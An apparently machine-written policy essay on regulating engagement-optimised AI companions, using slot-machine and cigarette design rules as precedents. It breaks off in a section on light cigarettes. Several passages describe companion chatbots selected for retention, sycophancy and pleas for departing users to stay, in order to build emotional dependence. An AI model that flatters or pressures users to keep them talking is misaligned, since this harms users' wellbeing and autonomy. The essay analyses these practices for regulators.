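# Regulating AI companions built for engagement: what gambling and tobacco rules teach

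## What AI companions are and what a regulator has to decide

An AI companion is a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. People turn to companions for friendship, romance, comfort, advice, or practice at talking to other people. Some companions are dedicated apps, while others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that some users treat as a friend. Lawmakers paid companions little attention until late 2024, when the parents of a teenager who had taken his own life sued Character.AI over its chatbot's part in his death (Bernstein, *From Bans to Recalls*, Brookings Institution policy brief, 2026). California has since passed two statutes on companions, and New York and Colorado have passed chatbot laws.

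The worry behind these laws is partly about how chatbots reply to users in crisis. It is also that some companies train or choose their chatbots to keep people talking and coming back, a problem that develops more slowly and is harder to see.

### A definition by function

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of its maker's intentions or marketing. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing human traits and by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The state's second statute, Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, keeps the same wording.

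Replika clearly fits every part of the definition. It is a dedicated companion app in which users shape a character's looks and personality, and the company markets that character as a friend or partner.

ChatGPT is harder to classify. OpenAI sells it as a tool for writing, searching and coding, yet it speaks in the first person, uses the language of emotion and can draw on what a user told it weeks ago. A user who tells it about a divorce on Monday can pick up the subject on Thursday, which is something like a relationship across multiple interactions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators of the bill that became Adam's Law, includes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among the systems that "can also be companion chatbots", and notes that OpenAI's chief executive has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". Eichen and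 Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, likewise think a system probably falls under the law's definition of a companion chatbot if it can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when the user prompts it to.

The statute excludes three kinds of chatbot: those that serve only for customer service, productivity or technical help; video-game characters that can talk only about the game; and stand-alone voice speakers that form no lasting relationship. An assistant that fixes spreadsheets and also consoles its user does not fit the first exclusion, because it does not serve only for productivity. Switching off its memory would not clearly take it outside the law either, because the test is what the system is able to do, and the user could presumably switch the memory back on.

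New York's law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, refers to a chatbot's ability to keep a user's history or start conversations unprompted, which makes it slightly narrower than California's. A broad definition can impose duties written for romance apps on software that most people use for work. But a definition that depended on marketing would probably fail sooner, because a company could escape it by rewriting its app-store page, and users could carry on the same relationship with a general assistant that the rule did not cover. A shift by users or firms from a restricted product or feature to an unrestricted one is called substitution, and regulators of AI companions have to expect it.

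### How many people use companions

Estimates of AI companion use run from 4% to 72%, depending on who is asked and what the question is. The high figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 US teenagers, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The survey counted ChatGPT or Claude if respondents used it as a companion. A few months later, in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) asked Americans aged 13 to 17 what they had used chatbots for, and 16% said casual conversation. The two results are closer than they look. In the Common Sense survey, 33% of the teenagers had used AI for emotional support, friendship, intimate relationships or other personal interactions, according to Bernstein, so many of the 72% had evidently tried a companion without using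 it for any of these purposes.

Children below the usual age limits use these products too. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. The best recent numbers from outside the United States come from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

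For US adults the spread is just as wide:

- Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), from a February survey, has 4% of adults using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.
- Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), from May, has 35% who have tried a companion app at least once and 8% who call themselves frequent users.
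- Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, also from a May survey, has 27% of adult internet users in significant social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

Elon's category is broad. According to Newsday, it includes using chatbots for entertainment and relationship advice, as well as for romantic chat and company when alone. Still, 31% of the people in that group considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship "more complicated" than that (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). The 31% amounts to roughly 8% of adult internet users, which falls between Pew's two numbers.

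Someone drafting a rule needs both the large and the small estimates. The large ones approximate how many people a functional definition would cover. The small ones are closer to the number for whom the relationship matters, and those who come to harm are presumably a smaller group still. Many of them will be adults, whom a rule for minors would not protect. One in five American adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

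### How companions earn money, and what engagement optimisation is

Companies earn money from companions mainly through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and the three do not reward the same behaviour.

With a subscription, the user pays a fixed monthly fee, usually to unlock features that the free version lacks. Replika and Character.AI both work this way. The fee is the same for ten minutes a month as for five hours a day, and every reply costs the company computing power, so a very long conversation can lose it money. The company needs subscribers not to cancel. In-app purchases are single payments inside the product, such as for a character's new outfit or a bundle of extra messages. Income rises with each purchase, so the company can gain by using the user's emotional bond with the character to sell more. The California text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires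 operators to take reasonable measures to prevent certain practices with children, including soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The longer users spend in the app, the more adverts a company is paid to show, so of the three, advertising gives it the most direct reason to lengthen conversations. Bernstein describes companion companies as increasingly turning to advertising, and compares them with the social media companies that relied on it before them. She also argues that no single company can hold back, because a safer and less absorbing product loses its users to competitors. She infers this from incentives rather than measuring it. The argument seems strongest for products funded by advertising and weaker for subscription services, since some subscribers might well pay for a companion that makes it easy to stop talking.

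Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or designing a product to increase how long or how often people use it. It can be as ordinary as giving each half of a chatbot's users a different version for two weeks, then keeping the version people used more. If that version flattered people, or asked a new question whenever they tried to say goodnight, the company has selected for that behaviour without anyone having to intend it. After twenty rounds, the product may be much harder to stop using than anyone planned.

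Such comparisons usually measure retention, the share of users who come back after a set period. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them open it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 20%. High retention is not in itself a bad sign, since people also return to a good dictionary. But it doesn't measure whether users were glad to come back, so a company that bases its decisions on retention alone can do harm without noticing.

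Such steering may favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Bernstein identifies sycophancy and designing chatbots to seem human as the two main strategies companion companies use to create emotional dependence.

### Heavy use and compulsive use

Heavy use refers to how much a person uses a companion. Use is compulsive when the person finds it hard to stop and continues despite harm to themselves. The two overlap, but a rule that treats them as the same will apply to the wrong people.

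A daily limit of two hours would restrict a widower who cannot easily leave his house and talks to a companion for three hours every evening. His use is heavy, but he sleeps well, still phones his daughter, and went without the app for a week in hospital with little trouble. The limit would not affect a student who spends forty minutes a night on the same app, although she may be in a worse position. She always uses it after two in the morning, has deleted and reinstalled it three times, and is failing her first class of the day.

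Survey data suggest that many people who use AI often would not find it very hard to stop. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 about their use of AI of every kind. Among daily users, 42% said that a month without it would be very or somewhat hard. Not all of that 42% are compulsive users, since the question covered homework help as well as conversation and measured difficulty in stopping but not harm. Many people would find a month without a car hard, even though driving does them no harm. To identify compulsive use, a researcher has to establish harm as well, which can be difficult. Young people who use AI as a friend report more loneliness, for example, but Gallup's researchers, whom Gault quotes, could not determine whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

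### Why gambling machines and cigarettes are the precedents

Legal scholars have proposed many models for governing companions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* surveys several, drawn from product liability law, medical device rules, the licensing of engineers and family law. The argument for family law is that the state already intervenes in relationships where one party has too much power over the other. Bernstein prefers to regulate companions like drugs, with approval before sale and recall afterwards. These proposals mostly concern which branch of law should apply. A drafter can learn much less from them about whether a particular measure will change what people do.

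Gambling machines and cigarettes are better guides to regulating AI companions than social media is. Social media resembles companions more closely, but its regulation is younger and has left fewer recorded results. Makers of slot machines and cigarettes adjusted the product itself to increase use, the first through the speed of play and the pattern of wins, and the second through how nicotine reached the smoker. Regulators tried many measures, including stake limits, forced breaks, on-screen messages, printed warnings, advertising bans, minimum ages and lawsuits, and researchers recorded what followed. Some of the measures did very little, and this record can help regulators avoid copying them. For example, California's first companion statute required a reminder every three hours to take a break for users known to be minors. By then, gambling researchers had spent years testing similar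 reminders on players.

AI companions differ from slot machines and cigarettes mainly in that they produce speech and can benefit their users. Speech makes them harder to inspect. An official can look up a slot machine's stake, speed and payout rate, and cigarettes of the same brand are much alike. But a companion writes different words for each person, so there is no single setting to regulate. Speech also brings constitutional protections, especially in the United States, that nobody could claim for the spin of a slot machine.

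Users report benefits from AI companions, so a regulator cannot treat every fall in use as a success. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 59% of companion users in the Elon survey agreed that AI gives them the support they need. In a study of students by Maples and colleagues, which Bernstein cites even though it runs counter to her argument, 3% of participants reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports do not establish that the companion made the difference, but they are enough to rule out treating every hour of use as harmful. Health officials can count any fall in smoking as a gain. If fewer people talk to companions, some of those who stopped may have escaped a harmful habit, while others may have lost their only conversation of the day. Gambling lies between the two, because most regulators accept it as a pastime and try to reduce the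 harm without abolishing it.

### The regulator's decisions, in order

A regulator faces four decisions, which it makes sense to take in order because a mistake in an early one undermines the later ones.

A regulator first has to find out how the company tuned the product. The company chose between versions of the chatbot using some measure, such as time spent, retention, users' ratings or sales. Until the regulator knows which measure, it cannot tell a product that people like from one optimised to keep them using it, or know which feature to restrict.

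The regulator next has to decide whether the product harms people, which people, and how badly, compared with what they would otherwise have been doing. This includes distinguishing heavy use from compulsive use and considering the product's benefits.

A regulator needs to settle this before choosing a measure. A design limit restricts what the product may do or contain, such as messages that plead with a departing user to stay. Limits on use restrict time or spending, with either a hard cap that the user cannot exceed or a soft cap that the user can exceed after an extra step. A reminder suggests a break or states a fact but does not prevent further use. Age rules depend on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Liability leaves the design to the company but makes it pay for the harm. A regulator can combine these measures, but they differ considerably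 in cost and in how easily a company or a determined user can evade them.

Finally, the regulator has to decide how to tell whether the rule worked. It has to do this before the rule takes effect, while it can still record levels of use and harm without the rule. Counting minutes on the regulated app will not be enough. If teenagers leave a companion app after a new restriction and have the same conversations with a general assistant, the app's figures will fall, but the teenagers may be no better off.

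## How slot machines were designed for continuous play

A computer fixes the outcome of a slot machine spin as soon as the player presses the button, and the turning reels only display it, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work*. A designer can therefore set the odds separately from what the player sees. Gambling researchers call such built-in properties "structural characteristics", a term that also covers the speed of play and the size of the stake.

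### From a random number to the reels

On older slot machines, the reels set the odds. Three reels with 22 stops each can land in 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 ways, so a jackpot had to come up at least once in that many spins on average. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, describes how the industry got around this limit. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes patented a machine in which a computer chose the result. The patent described a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

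Double Diamond Deluxe, a three-reel game used in Ontario, works this way. For each reel:

1. A random number generator produces a number from 1 to 72.
2. The number picks out a position on the virtual reel, a list of 72 positions in the computer's memory. All 72 are equally likely.
3. A table links each virtual position to one of the 22 stops on the physical reel. Several positions can lead to the same stop.
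4. The physical reel turns and halts at that stop. The machine pays if the symbols on the payline, the middle row of the window, form a winning combination.

The designer can mislead the player through the table in the third step. Harrigan and Dixon (2009) found in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play* that one virtual position on the game's first reel leads to a Double Diamond, the top symbol, while five lead to each of the blanks just before and after it. Designers call this clustering. When the reel stops on either blank, the player sees the Double Diamond directly above or below the payline.

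Suppose each of the three reels has one jackpot symbol, clustered like this. The table below compares these reels with reels that work as they appear to, with 22 equally likely stops.

| | Reels as they appear | Clustered virtual reels |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the payline, one reel | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | 1 in 72 (1.4%) |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below it, one reel | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 10 in 72 (13.9%) |
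| All three jackpot symbols in view, but not all on the payline | 1 in 410 | 1 in 281 |
| Jackpot | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 373,248 |

At 600 spins an hour, a player of the clustered machine would see all three jackpot symbols in the window about twice an hour but would hit the jackpot about once every 622 hours. Losses like these, which look close to wins, are called near misses. The computer draws every number at random, so testing the random number generator alone would reveal nothing wrong.

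Slot machine manufacturers knew from the start that virtual reels could mislead players. When Nevada's Gaming Control Board considered the technology in 1983, the manufacturer Bally wrote that it would leave the player "visually misled", but that Bally would sell such machines if the board approved them and there was demand. The lawyer for its rival IGT called extra jackpot symbols beside the payline "false advertising", then told the board that IGT would certainly want to offer them if the rules allowed it, because they were a competitive advantage. The board approved virtual reels unanimously. By 1989, according to one of the state's gaming commissioners, nearly every machine on every casino floor in Nevada produced near misses in some form. This history fits Bernstein's argument that no companion company can hold back alone without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage.

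Video machines do not need the mapping table, since an animated reel can have any number of symbols. Their designers can instead put few copies of a valuable symbol on the first reel and more on later ones, which the industry calls starving a reel. In the Australian game Dolphin Treasure, the first reel has one King among its 30 symbols, the second has two, the third four and the fourth five. To win a prize, matching symbols must run from the leftmost reel. Kings land together on the third and fourth reels about once in 45 spins, but on the first three reels only once in 3,375. Australian standards forbid makers from deliberately programming near misses, but this game's reels regularly produce them.

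### Losses disguised as wins

Video slot machines let a player bet on many lines at once, each a different path across the screen. Someone who bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines stakes $1. If only one line wins and it pays 30 cents, the machine flashes, plays a tune and adds 30 cents to the credit display, although the player has lost 70 cents on the spin. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

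Harrigan and Dixon calculated how often one version of Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a video slot game with 15 lines, plays a win celebration when the player has lost money. A player who bets on every line gets a payout on 33.5% of spins, and 60.7% of those payouts are smaller than the total bet. (The paper's conclusion gives the latter figure as 35%, which contradicts its own analysis.) In 100 spins, the machine would play about 33 celebrations, about 20 of them for losses. With a bet on only one line, it would play about five celebrations.

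### Rewards, speed and the removal of pauses

Each press of the button has the same small chance of a payout, so rewards arrive after an unpredictable number of presses. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule. Harrigan and Dixon note that it makes people respond rapidly and continue long after the rewards stop. The slot machine game Lobstermania adds a second schedule. Three lobster symbols open a bonus round in which the player always wins something, and these rounds supply about a fifth of all the money won. Someone playing all 15 lines, at one spin every three seconds, would reach a bonus round about every six minutes.

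Faster play increases both the number of rewards and the amount a player loses per hour. Harrigan and Dixon timed the mechanical games at about six seconds a spin and the video games at about three. Pressing the spin button a second time stops the video reels early and cuts the time to about 1.5 seconds. If a player stakes $1 a spin and the machine keeps 7.5% of all stakes, the player loses an average of $45 an hour at six seconds a spin, $90 at three and $180 at 1.5.

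Designers have removed many of the pauses in which a player might stop. Most Australian machines accept banknotes, and in some places a player can carry credit to another machine on a printed ticket. Online, auto-play removes the need to press a button for each spin. *Offering an auto-play feature likely increases total gambling activity at online slot-machines* reports a 2024 experiment at a working online casino, where players could set 10 to 100 spins in advance. The spins still came three seconds apart, as Swedish law required, and players could cancel at any time. The feature probably increased total gambling, though the evidence is preliminary. The Ontario machines still had one long pause. When a player won more than $125 on Lobstermania, the screen froze for about five minutes until an attendant had paid in cash.

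These changes are meant to increase what the industry calls "time on device". The Australian Institute of Family Studies takes the term from the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who spent years doing fieldwork among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Schüll pairs it with a second aim, revenue per available customer. Longer play raises revenue because a slot machine earns something on almost every spin. An AI companion funded by advertising also earns more from longer use, but one funded by subscriptions does not.

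Schüll also wrote of "the constant cycling of player action". In *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, Harris and Griffiths (2017) connect this cycling with a state of absorption in which players stop noticing their surroundings and make few deliberate decisions. Griffiths had seen a similar state in British amusement arcades, where regular players made up to 100 plays in ten minutes and seemed to be on "automatic pilot", except briefly when the machine offered a choice about nudging a reel. He observed the players without interviewing them, so he could not tell whether the machines had produced this state or had attracted people prone to it.

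### What the experiments found

The evidence is strongest for losses disguised as wins. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 experiments, 11 of which dealt with disguised losses. In five of these, players overestimated how often they had won, and two studies traced the error to the winning sounds. *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation* (Myles, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) later found the same overestimation in a large online sample. It is less certain whether disguised losses also make people play longer, because most of these experiments measured beliefs, arousal or a preference between machines.

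In the review by Barton and colleagues, nine studies linked near misses to a stronger wish to play, and most of those that measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, found that it rose. Players also tended to find near misses unpleasant. The effects on gambling behavior were much less consistent. Three studies reported longer sessions, while three found no effect on how much people gambled. One study found that people bet more after a near miss, another that they bet less, and a third found no difference.

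Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) argue in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that even the best-known evidence that near misses prolong play is weak. Kassinove and Schare had people play 50 spins, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of them, then withheld all wins and near misses and counted how many more spins each person played. The averages were 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 spins, respectively. The spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few very persistent players could have produced the peak at 30%. In the opening phase of a study by Côté and colleagues, a near miss came before every win, and a player who had just seen a near miss had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, which is not true of any real slot machine.

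Pisklak and colleagues then compared near misses with losses that looked nothing like a win, first in pigeons and then in people. After the wins stopped, near misses did not keep either species playing longer. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) still presents near misses on 30% of spins as a cause of longer play. Palmer (2023) tested the near-miss effect in a series of preregistered online experiments, each with between 148 and 172 participants, but measured motivation, mood, speed and bet size, not how long people chose to continue. A regulator who wants to restrict near misses would do better to argue that they misrepresent the odds, as the mapping table shows, than that they prolong play.

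There is more evidence for an effect of speed, though it comes mostly from small studies. Harris and Griffiths reviewed 11 studies, nine of them experiments. Players generally rated faster games as more exciting, but there was less evidence that speed changed their behaviour. In the largest trial, Sharpe and colleagues modified machines in Australian gambling venues and observed 779 gamblers. Slowing the game from 3.5 to 5 seconds a spin made no significant difference to time spent, bets placed or money lost. Delfabbro and colleagues tested the same two speeds on 24 gamblers in a laboratory. They played more games on the faster setting but did not spend significantly more.

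The venue trial could have missed an effect of speed. The participants knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, and the trial included too few problem gamblers to show whether they responded differently. It also compared two fairly slow settings, when the Ontario video games could run at 1.5 seconds. A much larger change does seem to have an effect. Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2023) gave British participants £4 each to play a commercial online roulette game, either at normal speed or slowed to one spin a minute. According to *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a 2024 review, the 1,002 players gambled less money on the slow version but spent more time on it. A regulator who measured only time would have judged the slowdown a failure. Making an AI companion reply more slowly could also increase the time people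 spend on it, and the regulator would have no record of money lost to show whether the change had helped in another way.

Newer experiments suggest that some slot machine features affect how people play and others may not. In *The Effects of Sensory Feedback on Simulated Online Slot Machine Gambling* (2025), richer sounds and visuals after a win made people start the next spin sooner, but did not change the size of their bets or how they described the experience. Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested whether a choice of themes affects how people play slots, and found no evidence that it did (*Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product characteristic?*, 2025). A feature can look manipulative but have little effect, so a drafter should want evidence on each one before restricting it.

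### How researchers learned this from design sheets

Much of this knowledge comes from documents that were not meant for the public. Manufacturers write a probability accounting report, or PAR sheet, for each game, which lists the symbols on every reel, the prizes and the odds. Harrigan and Dixon obtained 23 of these sheets, covering four IGT games, through a freedom-of-information request in Ontario. They believed theirs was the first study of problem gambling to use the actual sheets for games approved in North America.

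The sheets showed differences that a player could hardly have detected. Ontario had approved several versions of Lobstermania that looked identical but returned different shares of the money staked, from 85% to 96.2%. At $1 a spin, $10 lasts an average of 67 spins on the 85% version and 263 on the 96.2% version.

The sheets gave the chance of a payout only for each line separately, about 5%, but most players bet on many lines at once. To find the rate per spin, Harrigan and Dixon had to write a program that went through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The disguised losses showed up in the figures only after this calculation. The sheets also did not cover sounds, animations or speed, so the two researchers spent about 60 hours playing the games in a casino, timing spins with a watch.

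A regulator therefore needs the design documents, someone who can do calculations from them, and observations of the product in use. Many regulators have lacked at least one of these. The Australian Institute of Family Studies reports that Australian regulators neither examine PAR sheets directly nor keep them, and leave testing to licensed private firms that certify whether a game meets the technical standard. A game can meet such a standard even if a fifth of its spins are losses presented as wins.

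Nobody can list all of an AI companion's possible replies the way Harrigan and Dixon listed every result of a slot machine spin. The closest equivalent of a PAR sheet is the company's record of which versions of the companion it compared and what measure it used to choose between them.

### Whether the machine or the player causes the harm

Gambling companies often argue that slot machines are harmless to most people and that the problems come from a minority who were already vulnerable. If that fully explained the problems, changing the machines should have little effect on how ordinary players behave.

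Faster play can reduce gamblers' self-control. In Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020), 50 regular gamblers without a gambling problem played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back from responding whenever a certain colour appeared, and they did this significantly worse at the faster speeds, though they believed they were in control throughout. Newcomers' play also changes with practice. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues in which 60 students who had never played slots played three sessions of 200 spins, about a week apart. They played faster and varied their bets less as they went on. Neither experiment demonstrates harm, and people speed up at most things they practise, but in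 both, people with no history of gambling problems responded to the machine.

The companies' reply also has some support. In *Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines*, Krébesz, Ötvös and Fekete (2023) found that ordinary people voiced the same mistaken beliefs as problem gamblers during simulated play, but did not lose control. So distorted thinking during play does not by itself make someone a problem gambler.

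A small Danish study by Linnet and colleagues, which Harris and Griffiths review, suggests how machine design and player vulnerability combine. It compared 15 pathological gamblers with 15 people who had no gambling problem. On a machine with a two-second cycle, nine of the pathological gamblers and one of the others played until the experimenters stopped them. With a three-second cycle, the numbers were six and three, and the difference was no longer significant. The result is only suggestive, because the groups were tiny and the experimenters could not control who won. If it is right, the faster machine had its greatest effect on the people least able to stop.

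Even if the companies were right about who is harmed, they would still earn much of their money from those people. Harrigan and Dixon cite an estimate that problem gamblers supplied about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue, compared with 22% for casino table games. The estimate doesn't establish whether the machines caused these people's gambling problems or attracted people who already had them. In either case, such a company would lose money by making its machines easier to leave. A regulator could ask AI companion companies for the equivalent figure, the share of revenue from users who show signs of compulsive use.

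## How cigarettes were designed to create and keep dependence

Cigarettes act on the senses, as slot machines do through sight and sound, but they also deliver nicotine, a drug that reaches the brain within seconds of a puff. Cigarette makers spent decades learning to control how much nicotine smokers get and how easily they can inhale it. Internal company papers released through lawsuits record much of this work. The most instructive example for regulators is probably the "light" cigarette, which scored low for tar and nicotine on an official test even though its smokers inhaled about as much as before.

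### From the lungs to the brain

Smokers inhale nicotine on tiny droplets of tar. It passes through the lining of the lungs into the blood, and the arteries carry it to the brain. There it binds to receptors and triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* says nicotine takes 10 to 20 seconds to reach the brain, but in brain scans that *Radiosynthesis, Preclinical, and Clinical Positron Emission Tomography Studies* describes, it appeared about five seconds after a puff. A cigarette contains 10 to 14 mg of nicotine, and the smoker absorbs about a tenth of it.

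A drug is generally more addictive the faster it takes effect, probably because the user learns to connect the effect with the act that caused it. Nicotine from smokeless tobacco takes about 30 minutes to peak in the blood, which seems to make it less addictive. *Small pouches, but high nicotine doses* reports an experiment in which regular smokers rated the "head buzz" they felt. The buzz from a cigarette was strongest at the first check, after two minutes. The buzz from a strong nicotine pouch, which releases the drug through the lining of the mouth, was about as strong but peaked after five minutes.

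A puff delivers 100 to 150 micrograms of nicotine and a whole cigarette 1 to 2 mg, according to *Nicotine and Cardiovascular Health*. A cigarette therefore supplies roughly ten doses, and a pack of 20 about 200. Nearly every puff brings a reward, whereas a slot machine pays out unpredictably. Because nicotine acts quickly, smokers can also adjust the dose while smoking, drawing harder when the smoke feels weak.

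Withdrawal gives smokers another reason to smoke, because the next cigarette relieves discomfort that earlier ones caused. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the major US cigarette companies had broken a racketeering law by deceiving the public. She found that a smoker's brain adapts to the constant presence of nicotine and works abnormally without it, and that about 80% of people have withdrawal symptoms when they go without it. She restated many of her findings in a 2012 *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

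Nicotine may not fully explain dependence on cigarettes. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* describes a 1995 slide deck in which Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, called nicotine "but one of the determinants of smoking behavior", alongside psychological and social ones. The company had an interest in this view, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was then arguing the opposite. But it also pointed out that nicotine replacement products often fail to replace cigarettes. AI companions deliver no drug, so any dependence they create must come from psychological and social sources.

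### Setting the amount of nicotine

The nicotine in tobacco leaf varies with the plant, so a manufacturer can raise or lower the amount in a cigarette by changing the blend. Reconstituted tobacco, a sheet made from stems and scraps in a process similar to papermaking, gives finer control. Factories can treat the sheet with additives during production. R.J. Reynolds was using it in its filter brand Winston by 1954, according to a National Academies timeline.

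Kessler found that the companies designed cigarettes to "precisely control nicotine delivery levels" and to give doses large enough to create and sustain addiction. The companies objected that talk of manipulation would make people think they spiked cigarettes with extra nicotine. She answered that she had instead found that they combined many design choices, including blend, paper, filter and additives, none of which alone determined how much nicotine a cigarette delivered.

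Smoking-machine measurements are consistent with a deliberate nicotine target, though they don't prove one. The U.S. Surgeon General's *How Tobacco Smoke Causes Disease* (2010) reports that between 1954 and 1993 the sales-weighted averages for American cigarettes fell from 38 to 12 mg of tar and from 2.7 to 0.95 mg of nicotine, so nicotine per milligram of tar rose by about 11%. From 1981 the nicotine average stayed at around 0.9 mg. Philip Morris was able to make cigarettes with less. In 1989 it test-marketed Next, which had very little nicotine, and withdrew it two years later.

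### Ammonia and the acidity of smoke

Nicotine in smoke is mainly in two forms, protonated and free-base. The protonated form carries an extra hydrogen ion, so it evaporates and crosses cell membranes less easily than the free-base form. The free-base share rises as acidity falls. In water, this share is 1 / (1 + 10^(8.0 − pH)), where 8.0 is the pH at which half the nicotine is in each form. That gives 1% at pH 6.0, 3% at 6.5, 9% at 7.0 and 20% at 7.4.

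Smoke droplets are not simple solutions in water, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. *Research Progress on Nicotine Control Methods in Tobacco Products*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Duan and colleagues in which adding acid to shredded tobacco reduced the free-base share of nicotine from 14% to 7%.

Ammonia makes smoke less acidic. According to *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke*, internal documents show that Philip Morris began using ammonia while trying to make a sturdier reconstituted tobacco sheet. Marlboro's market share then rose suddenly in the 1960s, and competitors who took the cigarettes apart concluded that ammonia had raised the pH of their smoke. *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* credits the resulting free-base nicotine for Marlboro's success. The timing is consistent with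 that explanation, but Marlboro's advertising campaign, one of the best known of the century, may also explain the growth.

The size of ammonia's effect on nicotine uptake is still disputed. Tobacco companies have denied any effect, while the FDA argued that alkaline additives speed up absorption. *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* notes that the smoke of most cigarettes is acidic, at pH 5.5 to 6.0, yet the lungs absorb its nicotine rapidly, probably because it dissolves in lung fluid at pH 7.4. If so, added ammonia would make little difference to absorption in the lungs. One study found no difference in smokers' blood nicotine after cigarettes with different ammonia levels. But as *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers of and sidestream smoke* points out, the study did not test cigarettes with very low ammonia.

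Even ammonia's effect on taste is unclear. Kessler wrote that companies added ammonia to make cigarettes taste less harsh, but *An Analytical Perspective on Determination of Free Base Nicotine in E-Liquids* attributes harshness to free-base nicotine, which ammonia increases.

In Project MIX, Philip Morris tested cigarettes with groups of additives and measured the ammonia in their smoke, but the company left the ammonia results out of its published report. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* recovered them from internal files. Ammonia had risen significantly with two of the three groups. The cigarettes with additives also produced more smoke particles, so dividing the ammonia by the weight of the particles shrank most of the increases or turned them into decreases. For example, if ammonia rises by 10% and particles by 20%, ammonia per milligram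 of particles falls by 8%, although the smoker inhales more ammonia.

### Sugars, flavours and menthol

A first cigarette is usually unpleasant, and manufacturers lose anyone who stops there. They add liquorice, honey and other flavourings to the tobacco. Sugars also form acids as they burn, which make the smoke milder by lowering its pH, whereas ammonia raises it. The U.S. Surgeon General concluded in 2010 that such changes could increase the risk of addiction by making smoke easier to inhale, though this was not a measured effect.

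The documents are much more explicit about menthol, which cools and numbs the throat. *Menthol and initiation of cigarette smoking* quotes a company document that described first-time smokers' reactions as generally negative and added that "initial negatives can be alleviated with a low level of menthol". A memo writer at Brown & Williamson thought that the company's Kool brand might have too much menthol for beginners, and that a successful "starter" cigarette would need low irritation, little tobacco taste and little menthol. *Menthol cigarettes and the public health standard* quotes another document, which says of Newport that "the base of our business is the high school student".

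Companies acted on this knowledge. *Marketing of menthol cigarettes and consumer perceptions* summarises work by Kreslake and colleagues, who found that between 2000 and 2007 manufacturers launched two low-menthol brands, lowered the menthol in two existing brands and raised it in another. Cigarette makers need a separate brand for each kind of smoker, whereas the maker of an AI companion could have the software adjust itself to each user.

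Menthol numbs the throat, which can let smokers inhale more deeply and for longer, and so potentially take in more nicotine per puff, according to *Use of Menthol Cigarettes, Smoking Frequency, and Nicotine Dependence Among US Youth*. It is harder to establish that menthol makes people more dependent, and a 2011 review, *Menthol cigarette smoking and nicotine dependence*, found the evidence limited. There is a stronger case that menthol helps people start smoking.

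### Ventilated filters and the "light" cigarette

From 1960 to 1966 the US government did not let companies advertise low tar and nicotine as less harmful. Then the Public Health Service recommended reducing both, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would generally permit claims about tar and nicotine based on a standard test, in which a machine smoked each cigarette with puffs of fixed size and timing. The policy seemed sensible because early studies had suggested that less tar meant less cancer.

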